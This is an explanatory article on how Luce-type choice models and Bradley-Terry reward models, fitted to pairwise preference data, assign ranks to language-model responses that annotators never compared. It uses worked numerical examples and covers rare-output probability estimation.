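# How Luce-type choice models rank responses that are rarely or never sampled in preference data

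## What do preference data record, and what does a Luce-type model assume about them?

Luce-type choice models are probability models of how people pick one option out of several, based on a rule that the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. Psychologists, economists and sports statisticians have long used them to combine many separate choices into one ranking, and developers of large language models now use them for a similar purpose. A language model can produce an enormous number of texts in response to the same prompt. People compare a handful of those texts, a Luce-type model fitted to their choices gives every text a score, and the scores guide further training. Nobody has read almost all of the texts scored this way, and the ranks of these unread texts come partly from the data and partly from what the model assumes about choice.

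### How one record comes about

A preference record starts with a prompt, such as a question about how to get red wine out of a wool rug. A language model, called the sampling policy in this role, produces two or more responses (or completions), each a complete text. It draws each response at random, some with far higher probability than others, and in practice it may be a mix of several models. An annotator then reads the responses and picks the best one. The responses shown together are called the menu, and in most preference data the menu holds two. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which a human judges between two responses to the same prompt and developers fit a function, called the reward model, to many such judgements. The reward model takes in a prompt and a response and returns a number. Since it works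 on any text, it also gives predictions for prompts and responses outside the data.

The bare record holds the prompt, the menu of responses and the choice. It omits the probability with which the sampling policy produced each response, and all the other responses the policy might have produced. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10^47 possible texts that are ten word-pieces long. Most are gibberish, but there are still too many sensible paragraphs for any annotation budget to cover.

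Two separate random processes produce each record. The sampling policy generates the responses, and the annotator chooses between them. People easily confuse the two processes because both attach probabilities to responses. Suppose the policy answers the question about the rug with advice on cold water and dish soap in 40% of draws, and with a warning that the wrong cleaner will ruin wool in one draw out of 5,000. The warning then turns up about twice in 10,000 draws. That count doesn't measure what annotators prefer, and they might well choose the warning four times out of five when they see it. A response that the policy produces constantly may also lose most of its comparisons.

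A Luce-type model models only the annotator's choice. When a statistician fits one, the calculation uses the probability of each recorded choice given its menu and ignores how the menu came about. Sampling frequency still determines how much evidence there is about each response. Fang and colleagues point out that the usual analysis also assumes that the choice of which items to compare is independent of the items' strength, but that the two may be linked in real comparison networks. In language-model data, for example, if earlier rounds of training have pushed the sampling policy towards responses that people like, those responses appear in menus more often than poor ones.

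### Luce's axiom and the ratio form

Take a large set of options T and a smaller menu S that contains some of them. Luce's choice axiom relates the choices from one to the choices from the other:

P(i from S) = P(i from T) / (sum of P(k from T) over every k in S)

In words: start with the shares that the options get on the large menu, strike out whatever is missing from the small one, and rescale the rest so that they add up to 1. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, write the same axiom as a product. The probability of choosing i from T equals the probability that the choice from T falls somewhere in S, times the probability of choosing i from S alone. They also prove it equivalent to a statement about odds, namely that the odds of one option against another do not depend on what else is on the menu. This constant-odds property goes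 by the name of independence of irrelevant alternatives, or IIA. (A different condition in voting theory has the same name, and wherever it comes up below it appears as "IIA in the voting sense".)

Luce's argument for the axiom was narrower than its later use suggests. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) reports that he pictured a chooser who first narrows the options to a subset and then picks from it. He argued that the grouping should make no difference, but only for simple two-stage decisions. He granted that in complex choices the result probably depends on which subsets the chooser forms along the way. It is not obvious whether comparing two 500-word answers counts as a simple decision.

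The ratio form follows in two lines, provided that every option has some chance of winning (a separate clause of the axiom deals with options that never win). Pick any positive constant c and define the weight of option i as w(i) = c × P(i from T). Put these weights into the axiom, and c cancels from the top and the bottom:

P(i from S) = w(i) / (sum of w(k) over every k in S)

A Luce-type model gives each option one positive weight, and the probability of choosing an option from any menu is its weight divided by the sum of the weights in that menu. The weights are unique except for their common scale, because doubling all of them changes no probability.

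If T is the set of all possible responses, this derivation bases the weights on choices from a menu that no annotator could ever face. The constant-odds version avoids this problem. According to Rodríguez's notes on the multinomial logit (the economists' name for the same model), Luce derived the formula from this version. It gives one response, the yardstick, a weight of 1 and defines w(i) as the odds of response i against the yardstick when only those two are compared. These odds stay the same on any larger menu that contains the yardstick, so the shares must be proportional to the weights. The same is true of menus without the yardstick, since removing it doesn't change the odds among the other responses. As Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues state it, the theorem covers any set of options, however large, as long as each menu is finite. So if the axiom holds for annotators across all possible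 responses, every possible response has a weight. But this requires the axiom to hold for choices that nobody has made and, for most responses, nobody ever will make.

If responses A, B and C have weights 6, 3 and 1, the total is 10, and their shares are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 when all three are available. Without C, A's share is 6/9, or 2/3. A also gets 2/3 of the choices that go to either A or B when C is available. Adding a hundred more responses would shrink the shares of A and B, but their ratio would stay two to one.

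### The same model under other names

When the menu has two options, the ratio form becomes w(i) / (w(i) + w(j)), which is the Bradley-Terry model, the standard model for preference pairs. Ernst Zermelo developed it in the late 1920s to rate chess players, and Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, before Luce proposed his axiom.

When annotators rank a longer menu from best to worst, the corresponding model is the Plackett-Luce model. Han and Xu (2023), in *A Unified Analysis of Likelihood-Based Estimators in the Plackett-Luce Model*, characterise it by two conditions. Single choices obey Luce's axiom, and the chooser forms a ranking by picking a winner, setting it aside, and repeating this with what remains. With the weights above, the ranking A, B, C has probability 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45, and the reverse ranking C, B, A has probability 0.1 × 1/3, or about 0.03. The probabilities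 of the three rankings that place A above B (0.45, 0.15 and 0.067) again sum to 2/3.

Machine-learning papers usually work with the logarithm of the weight, r = ln w, and call it the reward. The ratio form then reads

P(i from S) = exp(r(i)) / (sum of exp(r(k)) over every k in S)

and this is the softmax, the function that language models themselves use to turn scores into probabilities for the next word-piece. (The shared formula is one more reason why people mix up the two choosers.) The rewards of A, B and C are about 1.79, 1.10 and 0. Only differences matter: A's lead over B is 0.69, and a lead of 0.69 means a win rate of 2/3 wherever on the scale it occurs. Adding 100 to all three rewards would change nothing, so a reward has no meaning on its own, and its sign has none either.

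Economists derive the same formula differently. They suppose that each option has a fixed utility plus a random disturbance drawn anew at each choice, and that the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the disturbances are independent across options and follow the Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right), the choice probabilities are exactly the softmax of the fixed utilities. *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) credits this construction to Holman and Marley and to the economist Daniel McFadden. *Human Preference Models*, Koyejo's Stanford course slides, equates the economist's utility with the reward in reinforcement learning. The exact shape of the noise makes little difference for pairs. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone-Mosteller model instead, and Hamilton and colleagues note that the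 two models give very similar fits in practice. The independence of the noise matters much more, as Debreu's objection shows.

### The product rule

Under Luce's axiom, the odds for some pairs of responses determine the odds for others. Suppose that annotators choose A over B at odds of 2 to 1 and B over C at odds of 3 to 1, but no one has compared A with C. Under the ratio form, the odds of A against C are w(A)/w(C), which equals w(A)/w(B) times w(B)/w(C), or 6 to 1. The model therefore predicts that A beats C in 6/7 of comparisons, about 86%.

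The statistician I. J. Good started from this multiplication of odds in 1955, and Hamilton and colleagues show how the Bradley-Terry model follows from it. Under an equivalent version, the product rule, the probability that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A must equal the probability of the same cycle in reverse. Here both are 1/14. Hamilton and colleagues also relay an argument by Jech for using the rule when two teams have never met. Jech counts A as having beaten C only if A beats B and B beats C, counts C as the winner if both results go the other way, and otherwise suspends judgement. A's chance is 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2 and C's is 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12, so the odds are again 6 to 1. Jech called this the one correct way to compare records in an incomplete tournament. Hamilton and colleagues find that claim "a little bold", which seems fair, because his argument assumes that results against B carry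 over to a match without B.

The rule also applies to menus of different sizes. *A Characterization of the Luce Choice Rule* proves that a set of choice frequencies fits Luce's model if and only if the product of the frequencies around every cycle of overlapping menus is the same in both directions. An analyst can therefore check data from pairs and longer menus together.

Fang and colleagues point out that n items form n(n−1)/2 pairs, each with a win rate that could in principle be anything, while Bradley-Terry has only n−1 free numbers. For 100 responses, 99 numbers determine 4,950 win rates. Having so few numbers to fit lets the model rank every response from sparse data, but no set of weights can reproduce preferences that form a cycle. Suppose annotators prefer a short answer to a well-sourced one, the well-sourced one to a friendly one, and the friendly one to the short one, each 70%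 of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, the fitted model would give all three answers the same weight and predict 50% for every pair instead of 70%.

### Debreu's buses

The economist Gérard Debreu raised the best-known objection to the axiom almost immediately, in 1960. It is now usually presented as an example about buses, which the University of Chicago course notes *Conditional Logit Models* (2023) attribute to McFadden. A commuter can drive or take a blue bus, cares only about travel time, and finds the two equally quick, so each gets a share of 1/2. The bus company then adds a red bus on the same route at the same speed. Because all three options have equal weights, Luce's formula gives each of them 1/3, as Bierlaire's *Nested logit models* sets out. The car's share drops from 1/2 to 1/3 even though the new bus differs from the old one only in color. Intuitively, the car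 should keep its 1/2 and each bus should get 1/4, but that would change the odds of the car against the blue bus from 1:1 to 2:1, which the axiom forbids.

Gul and colleagues give a sharper version with three buses and a train, again with invented numbers. In pairs, each bus beats the train 60% of the time. When all four are on the menu, each bus is chosen 20% of the time and the train 40%. The train therefore ranks below every bus in the pairs but above every bus on the full menu. A Luce model fitted to the pairs would give each bus weight 3 and the train weight 2, and would predict about 18% for the train on the full menu, less than half the 40% in the example.

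The buses are near-copies that differ only in details that do not matter to the chooser. In random utility terms, the formula fails because the disturbances are not independent. A commuter who feels like taking the bus this morning feels like taking either bus. Economists have models for this, such as the nested logit, which groups similar options. The formula can also fail when options overlap only partly. In another example from Gul and colleagues, one airline flies to two destinations and each of its two rivals flies to a different one of them. Travellers choose the larger airline 3/4 of the time when it is paired with either rival, so Luce's formula predicts that they choose it 3/5 of the time when all three are available. But a traveller who picks a destination at random, and then picks at random among the airlines that go there, would choose it half the time.

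The same pattern is easy to find among responses. If a menu contains one detailed answer and two refusals that differ only in how they apologise, the refusals correspond to the two buses. Gul and colleagues caution that whether two options are duplicates depends on the chooser and cannot be determined from the options alone. This also applies to responses. One annotator may treat two refusals with almost the same wording as interchangeable, while another cares a great deal that one of them gives a reason.

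Debreu's problem does not show up in menus of two. If the car and the two buses each win half of their pairwise comparisons, Bradley-Terry fits those comparisons perfectly with three equal weights. The weights give wrong predictions only when they are applied to a larger menu. Most preference data consist of pairs, so a perfect fit to the data is no evidence that the weights would correctly predict choices from larger menus.

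### Three ways for a response to be missing

The sampling policy never produced most possible responses, so they are absent from preference data and no annotator has judged them. Any reward the reward model assigns to such a response comes from what it learned about other texts.

Some responses that the policy produced are still missing from preference data. A developer may sample four responses to a prompt, show two to an annotator and discard the rest, or a filter may remove some before anyone sees them. We know the policy can produce a discarded response, but we have no evidence of how annotators would judge it. This evidence is easier to collect than for a response that was never sampled, because the text exists and someone could still show it to annotators alongside other responses.

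Other responses appeared in a menu but never won. Horan observes in *Extended Luce Rules* that empirical data, from consumer purchases to international trade flows, almost always include options that nobody chose. In preference data where every response appears in just one pair, exactly half of the responses have never won. Fitting a separate weight to each response from its own results would then push half of the weights towards zero and the corresponding rewards towards minus infinity. Hamilton and colleagues keep their estimates finite by requiring that, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Data in which each response appears in only one pair cannot meet that condition. But one loss is weak evidence of a low weight. Response B in the example above has three times the weight of C, yet if its only comparison is with A, it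 has a two-in-three chance of losing.

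## If a response was never produced, is its probability zero?

Luce's theory describes a chooser picking from a menu, and it applies equally to a language model picking its next token from a vocabulary. An option with no recorded choices may have probability zero, or a probability so low that it hasn't been picked yet. The ratio form can represent only the second case, because it gives every option a positive weight. Luce's axiom also allows probabilities of exactly zero, which change what a ranking means.

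### Zeros in Luce's theory

Luce derived the ratio form with the help of positivity, the assumption that each option in any pair has a positive chance of being chosen. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues show that, under the axiom, positivity rules out zero probabilities on menus of every size. Suppose option i had no chance on some large menu. By the axiom, that zero equals i's chance against j in a pair, times the chance that the choice from the large menu is i or j. Positivity makes the first factor positive, so the second must be zero, and j has no chance on the large menu either. The same argument gives every other option zero probability, which is impossible because the probabilities must sum to one.

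Positivity is a strong assumption. If the prompt asks for the capital of Australia, annotators may never choose "Sydney" when the menu includes "Canberra". We could give "Sydney" a weight of zero, but that weight would apply to every menu, including those without "Canberra". *Assortment and Price Optimization Under the Two-Stage Luce model* (2017), a paper on which products a shop should stock, calls it a key limitation of the standard model that a product no customer picks from one assortment must have zero attractiveness in all of them. And if two wrong answers both have weight zero, the formula gives 0/0 for a menu that holds only those two.

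Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues drop positivity and keep the axiom in its product form. Their theorem is that a chooser satisfies the axiom exactly when the choice probabilities have this form:

P(i from S) = w(i) / (sum of w(k) over every k in G(S)) if i is in G(S), and 0 otherwise

G(S) is the set of options on menu S that have a nonzero probability of being chosen. It must be rational in the sense of the weak axiom of revealed preference, which means that if the menu shrinks and at least one option in G(S) remains, the options with nonzero probability on the smaller menu are exactly the members of G(S) that remain. A rational rule first selects which options the chooser can pick, and Luce weights then divide the probability among them.

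This sorts all options into tiers. Two options share a tier if each sometimes beats the other in a pair. If one always wins, it belongs to a higher tier. Only options from the highest tier on a menu have a nonzero probability of being chosen. The proof defines weights relative to a reference option, as Luce's own derivation does, but it needs a separate reference option for each tier. The scale of the weights is therefore arbitrary within each tier, and weights from different tiers are not comparable.

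Suppose there are two right answers, "Canberra" with an explanation (weight 2) and "Canberra" alone (weight 1), and two wrong ones, "Sydney" with an explanation (weight 50) and "Sydney" alone (weight 10). When all four are available, the right answers have probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, and the wrong ones have probability zero. When only the wrong answers are available, the explained one has probability 5/6. Its weight of 50 has no effect when a right answer is available, and multiplying both wrong answers' weights by a thousand would change no probability.

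The odds between tiers are infinite, so the product rule fails when a chain of comparisons passes through a lower tier. Both right answers always beat "Sydney", so comparing them with each other through "Sydney" means multiplying infinity by zero, which is undefined. A true zero tells us which tier ranks higher but gives no finite distance between them. A reward model puts every response on one scale of finite numbers, so it can only approximate a true zero with a very large gap.

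Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also derive the tiers as a limit of the softmax. Each option has a utility u, a bias α and a weight exp(u/λ + α), where λ is the amount of noise in the choice. In the example, suppose the right answers have utility 1, the wrong ones have utility 0, and the biases are the logarithms of the weights above. With λ = 1, the two wrong answers together get 88% of the choices because of their large biases. With λ = 0.1 they get less than 0.1%, and their share goes to zero as λ does, while the right answers still split two to one.

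For human choosers, λ may depend on how much time they have. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone who must pick one of several QR codes and earns a euro for each black square in it. With only a few seconds, the person can check just a handful of squares and sometimes picks a worse code, but with unlimited time, they count every square and never do. On this account, a hurried annotator has some probability of choosing any response, even a plainly wrong one.

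### Losing always to one rival and sometimes to another

Tiers work only if "each sometimes beats the other" carries over from pair to pair: if it holds for A and B and for B and C, it must hold for A and C. *General Luce Model* (Echenique and Saito, 2017) gives a counterexample. Alice usually, but not always, picks wine over beer and beer over soda. She never picks soda when she could have wine. If beer shares a tier with both wine and soda, then wine and soda must also share a tier, and she should sometimes pick soda over wine.

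Suppose Alice gives wine, beer and soda weights of 9, 3 and 1, and never picks a drink if another available one is more than five times as good. When offered only beer and soda, she picks soda 1/4 of the time. When offered all three, she picks wine 3/4 of the time and beer 1/4. The product form of the axiom implies that she should pick soda from the full menu 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16 of the time, but she never does, because wine rules it out.

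Luce published two versions of the axiom that differ on this point. The 1957 version applies the product form to all menus, which leads to tiers. In his 1959 book, he kept the product form only for menus where every option sometimes beats each of the others. For the rest, he added a separate clause, under which removing an option that always loses to another on the menu leaves the other probabilities unchanged. Alice satisfies the 1959 version. The difference is easy to overlook because, as Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note, the two versions coincide under positivity.

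Echenique and Saito's general Luce model gives each option a positive weight and lets any subset of the menu have a chance. The weights divide the probability within that subset. The only requirement is a weaker form of the product rule, in which the odds around a cycle of menus must agree wherever both options in each step have positive probability. Echenique and Saito then add structure:

- In the two-stage model, some options dominate others, and the chooser ignores every option that something on the menu dominates.
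- In the threshold model, which covers Alice, one option dominates another when its weight is more than 1 + α times as large. Her α is 4.

With this extra freedom, adding an option can raise the share of an existing one. Suppose x, y and z have weights 1, 3 and 1, and z dominates y but not x. Against y alone, x is chosen 1/4 of the time. When z is added, y drops out and x is chosen half the time. According to *The Luce Model, Regularity, and Choice Overload* (2025), such an increase cannot happen in the tiered model, which is indistinguishable from a random utility model.

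Alice's case also has an advantage for ranking options. Wine and soda never have finite odds against each other, but both have finite odds against beer, and multiplying 3 by 3 gives the 9 to 1 ratio of their weights. Echenique and Saito prove that all weights are unique up to a common scale if such a chain connects every dominated option to the option that dominates it. With tiers, no such chain exists. Tiers seem plausible when annotators judge questions with one right answer, while Alice's pattern seems to better describe differences in quality that add up gradually. In either case, no finite run of losses can prove that an option's chance is exactly zero.

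### How rare is an unsampled response?

At each step, the sampling policy applies a softmax to finite scores, which gives every word-piece in the vocabulary a positive probability (apart from numerical rounding). The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its pieces, including the marker that ends it, so it is also positive. Under plain sampling, every text within the length limit is therefore possible, and an unsampled response is usually rare rather than impossible.

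A response that was never produced may be no less probable than the responses in the data. If a response has 100 tokens, and each has probability 1/2 given the ones before it, the whole response has probability 2^-100, or about 1 in 10^30. A response that an annotator read can easily be that improbable, since the policy had to produce some text. For long responses, it therefore makes more sense to ask about the total probability of a kind of response, such as all texts that recommend cold water.

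Suppose a kind of response has probability 1 in 10,000. The chance of missing it in 1,000 independent samples is 0.9999^1000, or about 90%. Even with 10,000 samples, the chance is about 37%.

If a response never appears in n samples, we can also put an upper bound on its probability. At the usual 95% level, the bound is the p that solves (1 − p)^n = 0.05. For large n this is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is very nearly 3. After 1,000 samples without the response, the bound is 0.3%, thirty times the true probability in the example. Lowering the bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 samples for a single prompt.

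Preference data usually contain far fewer samples per prompt. With two responses, the exact bound is 78%, and with four it is 53%. So if neither of the two responses on a menu recommends cold water, the policy might still recommend it most of the time.

### Truncated sampling

Some probabilities become exactly zero when developers change the sampling rule. In a common method called top-p or nucleus sampling, the program sorts the possible next word-pieces by probability, keeps the smallest group whose total probability reaches a chosen level, and rescales the probabilities within that group. Every other word-piece gets a probability of exactly zero at that step, so any text that needs one of them there also has a probability of zero.

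For example, suppose a tiny language where the first piece is a or b, each with probability 0.5. The piece after a is c (0.9) or d (0.1), and the piece after b is e or f (0.5 each). If the program keeps only the fewest most likely pieces whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9 at each step, it keeps both a and b at the first step. After a, it drops d because c alone reaches 0.9. After b, it keeps both e and f.

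| Text | Full softmax | Keep top 0.9 at each step | Delete "ad" and rescale whole texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ac | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.474 |
| ad | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| be | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.263 |
| bf | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.263 |
| Odds of ac to be | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.8 |

Applying Luce's rule to whole texts would give the last column, where the odds of "ac" to "be" stay at 1.8. Truncation instead moves all of the 0.05 from "ad" to "ac", because "ac" is the only remaining text that starts with a, and the odds rise to 2.0. Within each step, the remaining pieces keep their odds relative to each other, but the amount discarded depends on what came before, so the odds between complete texts change. Over hundreds of steps, these small changes can multiply.

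Each step in generating a response resembles the models of human choice. Some programs discard every word-piece that is less than a tenth as likely as the top one, which is the threshold model with α = 9. Top-p fits only the general Luce model. For example, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and a level of 0.8, it discards the third word-piece, but it would keep that piece if only one of the other two were available.

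The bound from zero sightings still holds for a truncated policy, but the policy will never produce "ad", however many samples are drawn. Someone with access to the model's probabilities and the sampling settings can tell whether a response is possible by checking whether each piece of its text survives truncation. If the developer later samples the same model without truncation, it will produce "ad" with probability 5%, even though no annotator has ever compared "ad" with another response.

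### Estimating small probabilities without waiting for a sample

A developer can calculate the probability of one exact text without sampling, by feeding the text to the model and multiplying the probabilities it assigns to the successive tokens. This takes a single pass. It is harder to calculate the probability of a kind of response with far too many members to list, or of a behaviour across many different prompts.

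*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested estimation methods against known probabilities. The tests used three small language models, with one, two and four layers, and eight ways of generating random inputs. The models always output the top-scoring word-piece, so only the input was random. For each combination of model and input generator, Wu and Hilton ran the model on 2^32 inputs, about 4.3 billion, to get reference probabilities, and picked up to 256 target word-pieces with probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each estimation method could use about 65,000 runs of the model, too few for ordinary sampling to find most targets even once.

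Their better methods used importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution in which the target is more common and then corrects for the change. If the target appears 10,000 times as often as it would under the original distribution, each appearance counts as 1/10,000. The other approach, activation extrapolation, fits a distribution to the model's internal numbers and estimates the target's probability from the tail of that distribution, so it works even if the target never appears.

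Wu and Hilton scored the estimates with a loss that depends only on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate. The loss is zero for a perfect estimate, 1.4 for one that is ten times too high and 6.7 for one that is ten times too low. On the four-layer model, the best importance sampling method averaged 1.48 and the best extrapolation method 2.16, compared with 2.62 for always guessing the same constant. Their results for squared error in logarithms correspond to a typical miss by a factor of about 5 for the best method and about 14 for the constant. That is a clear improvement on small models, but it came after a calibration step that used the true probabilities, which nobody has in practice.

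Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, worked with much larger models and asked a different question. If the probability that a prompt leads to a given unwanted output is tiny for every one of a few hundred prompts, how high will the highest such probability be among tens of thousands? They assume that the logarithm of the highest probability follows a power law in the number of prompts, fit that law to the ten highest probabilities in the small set, and extrapolate. As an invented example, suppose the highest probability is about 10^-8 for 100 prompts and 10^-6 for 1,000. Each tenfold increase in prompts then multiplies the exponent by three quarters, so the forecast is 10^-4.5 for 10,000 prompts and about 1 in 2,400 for 100,000.

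Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest value among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts, and 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the other forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of the extreme ones, had an average error of 2.4 powers of ten. Its forecasts were too low 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the main method. The main method's forecasts assume that later prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and they rely on a line fitted to only ten data points.

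In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) reused Wu and Hilton's test but replaced its loss, which is infinite when an estimate is exactly zero, as importance sampling estimates often are for the rarest targets. Their version adds a small constant to keep the loss finite and a setting that controls how much more it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. It is still a proper score, meaning that an estimator can't improve its expected score by reporting something other than its best estimate.

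They also proposed a new estimator based on multilevel splitting, which breaks one tiny probability into a chain of moderate ones. For example, a chance of 1 in a billion is about the same as the chance of thirty coin flips in a row coming up heads. The program starts with many random points in the space of the model's internal numbers, keeps those closest to producing the target, copies and perturbs them, and repeats. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

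The better method depended on how errors were scored. When errors in both directions counted about equally, the new estimator did better than the older extrapolation method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with it on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more, the older method did better because it tends to overestimate. Errors for individual targets were still large, with a spread of 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten across the methods. The reference values are also imprecise for the rarest targets. A target with probability 1 in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion runs, which leaves a standard error of about 48%.

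Most of this work estimates the chance of an event over random inputs, but a preference record concerns different responses to one fixed prompt. In a closer match described by Parulekar and Liu, Angell and colleagues (2026) fix the prompt, sample complete responses from a model altered to produce the target behaviour more often, and reweight those responses to match the original model. This needs far fewer samples than waiting for the original model to produce the behaviour.

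Even a perfect estimate of a response's probability would describe only the sampling policy, not what annotators prefer. For example, truncation lowers the probability of "ad" from 0.05 to 0 but doesn't change how annotators would rank it.

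## How does the model rank a response that nobody compared?

If each response has its own free weight, preference data don't determine the rank of an uncompared response. Any rank it gets comes from an assumption the statistician adds. A reward model instead computes the weight from the response's text, so an uncompared response gets its rank from the compared responses it resembles.

### One free weight per response

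Suppose annotators compare A with B ten times and choose A seven times, and nobody compares C with anything. Statisticians usually fit the weights by maximum likelihood, which means picking the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. Here the probability of the record is

(w(A) / (w(A) + w(B)))^7 × (w(B) / (w(A) + w(B)))^3

and it is highest when w(A) is 7/3 of w(B). The weight of C does not appear in the formula. If B has weight 1 and A has weight 2.33, then C could have weight 0.001, 2 or a million, and the fit would be equally good. C could therefore come last, in the middle or first. Luce's axiom implies that C has some weight, but the data put no limits on it.

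If annotators compare C with B five times and choose B every time, the likelihood gains a factor of (w(B) / (w(B) + w(C)))^5. With w(B) fixed at 1, this factor is 0.62 when C's weight is 0.1, 0.95 when it is 0.01, and 0.995 when it is 0.001. Lowering C's weight always improves the fit, so the estimated weight goes to zero and the reward to minus infinity. The fitting procedure in Newman (2022), *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*, repeatedly sets each item's weight to a fraction whose numerator is a sum over the item's wins and whose denominator is a sum over its losses. An item with no wins therefore gets weight zero in a single step, and an item with no losses gets an infinite weight.

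Such an estimate can be far off, since a response that beats B in 30% of comparisons will still lose five in a row about 17% of the time.

### The Zermelo-Ford condition

Zermelo in 1929 and Lester Ford in 1957 showed that the data give every item a finite weight, unique up to the common scale, exactly when, however we split the items into two groups, some item in each group has beaten an item in the other. Hamilton and colleagues use the same condition. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2022) also gives an equivalent version. For any two items i and j, there must be a chain of wins in which i beat some item, that item beat another, and so on down to j.

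We can check the chains by drawing a dot for each item and an arrow from the winner to the loser of each comparison. The condition holds if we can follow the arrows from every dot to every other dot.

It can fail in two ways. If nobody has compared any item in one group with any item in the other, we can multiply all the weights in one group by a thousand without changing the probability of any recorded choice. The likelihood is then flat, so infinitely many sets of weights fit equally well. C is in this position before its five comparisons, as a group of one. If the groups have been compared but one group won every time, multiplying that group's weights by a thousand makes those wins more probable and doesn't change the probability of any other recorded choice. The likelihood then keeps rising, and the gap between the groups grows without limit.

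*Modelling rankings in R* (Turner, van Etten and colleagues, 2019) illustrates both failures with made-up data. Suppose A and B have each beaten the other once, and so have C and D. The best estimate gives equal weights within each pair, but the ratio of A's weight to C's could be anything. If we add a single comparison in which A beats C, the fitted weights of both C and D become zero relative to those of A and B.

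Finite estimates also require some disagreement in the data. If one annotator ranks four responses and never contradicts herself, her favorite never loses and the condition fails. The arrows have to form loops, so the data must include at least as many comparisons as responses.

Even with many comparisons, the condition is likely to fail when the items vary widely in quality. *Grouped Sparse Paired Comparisons in the Bradley-Terry Model* (Yan, Xu and Yang, 2011) simulated about 100 items in a chain of ten groups, comparing each item once with every other item in its own group and the neighboring groups. When all the items had equal weights, the condition held in all 10,000 runs. It failed in 4.7% of runs when the best item had ten times the weight of the worst, and in 88% when it had a hundred times the weight. Each item was in roughly 20 to 30 comparisons, far more than a typical response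 gets.

Bong and Rinaldo's theorem helps to explain the pattern. It bounds the chance of failure using a quantity that depends on the weakest link in the comparison graph. Each comparison is weighted by p(1 − p), where p is one side's chance of winning, so a comparison between equals counts as 0.25 and one that a side wins 99% of the time counts as about 0.01. Comparing gibberish with a good answer therefore does very little to connect the two.

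### Comparisons across prompts

Annotators almost always compare responses to the same prompt. The answers about the rug form one group and the answers about Australia's capital form another, with no comparisons between them. As Bong and Rinaldo point out, no amount of such data can determine how two items from different groups rank. Adding 5 to the reward of every answer about the rug would not change the choices the model predicts within either group. A reward of 3 for one prompt therefore can't be compared with a reward of 1 for another unless something else links the two groups.

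In *ChoiceRank*, Maystre and Grossglauser (2017) prove the same thing for menus of any size. They use Luce's model to describe how people click through web pages, with the links on each page as the menu. In their example network, a visitor can get from any page to any other by clicking, but two of the pages never share a menu with the rest. Their weights relative to the others remain undetermined, because only shared menus connect the weights.

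A modest number of links can be enough. Yan and colleagues took their setting from college football, where a team plays 8 to 11 games inside its conference and at most three outside it. They prove that the estimates converge to the true weights as the conferences grow, even if each team has only a bounded number of outside opponents. Their main conditions are as follows:

- Any two teams in a conference share a fixed fraction of the conference as common opponents.
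- Any two conferences are linked directly or through one other conference, and the number of games on each link grows in proportion to the size of the smallest conference.
- The gap between the strongest and weakest teams doesn't grow too fast.

Han and Xu prove a similar result for a fixed number of groups, with menus of any bounded size and comparisons chosen at random. Comparisons between groups can be far rarer than comparisons within them. For menus of two, the expected number of between-group comparisons per item must still grow faster than the cube of the logarithm of the number of items.

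Neither theorem covers ordinary preference data, where the groups are small and have no comparisons between them. This matters little if the developer only wants to rank responses to one prompt, because adding a constant to all their scores doesn't change their order. But an unsampled response also has no comparisons linking it to the other responses to its own prompt, so the data don't determine its rank.

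### Pseudo-comparisons and priors

Statisticians usually avoid infinite and undetermined estimates by regularisation, which means adding a little invented data or, equivalently, a prior distribution over the weights. *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014) alters the win counts so that the graph becomes connected. The R package that Turner and colleagues describe instead adds a "ghost" item with a fixed weight, say 1. By default, each real item gets half a win and half a loss against the ghost, which creates a chain of wins between any two items.

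For a response C with no real comparisons, only the two invented half-results matter. Their contribution to the logarithm of the likelihood is

½ ln(w / (w + 1)) + ½ ln(1 / (w + 1)) = ½ ln w − ln(w + 1)

The slope of this expression is 1/(2w) − 1/(w + 1), which is zero only when w = 1. The fitted weight of C is therefore 1 and its reward is 0, regardless of the comparison results for the other responses.

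In the example where A beat B seven times out of ten, the same rule gives A a weight of 1.49 and B a weight of 0.67, with C between them. The model predicts that C would beat B in 60% of comparisons and A in 40%, even though no annotator has judged C. Uncompared responses land in the middle of the table in other datasets too. At the best fit, each item's wins, including the invented ones, equal the number of wins the model predicts. Adding up these equations for all compared items shows that their average chance of beating the ghost is exactly 50%, which is also the chance for an uncompared response.

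With one comparison per prompt, the winner gets a weight of 2.13 and the loser gets 0.47. Every possible text that nobody compared, including gibberish, has a weight of 1, so all of these texts tie for second place. The loser comes last, even though it may have been a decent answer that was compared with a better one.

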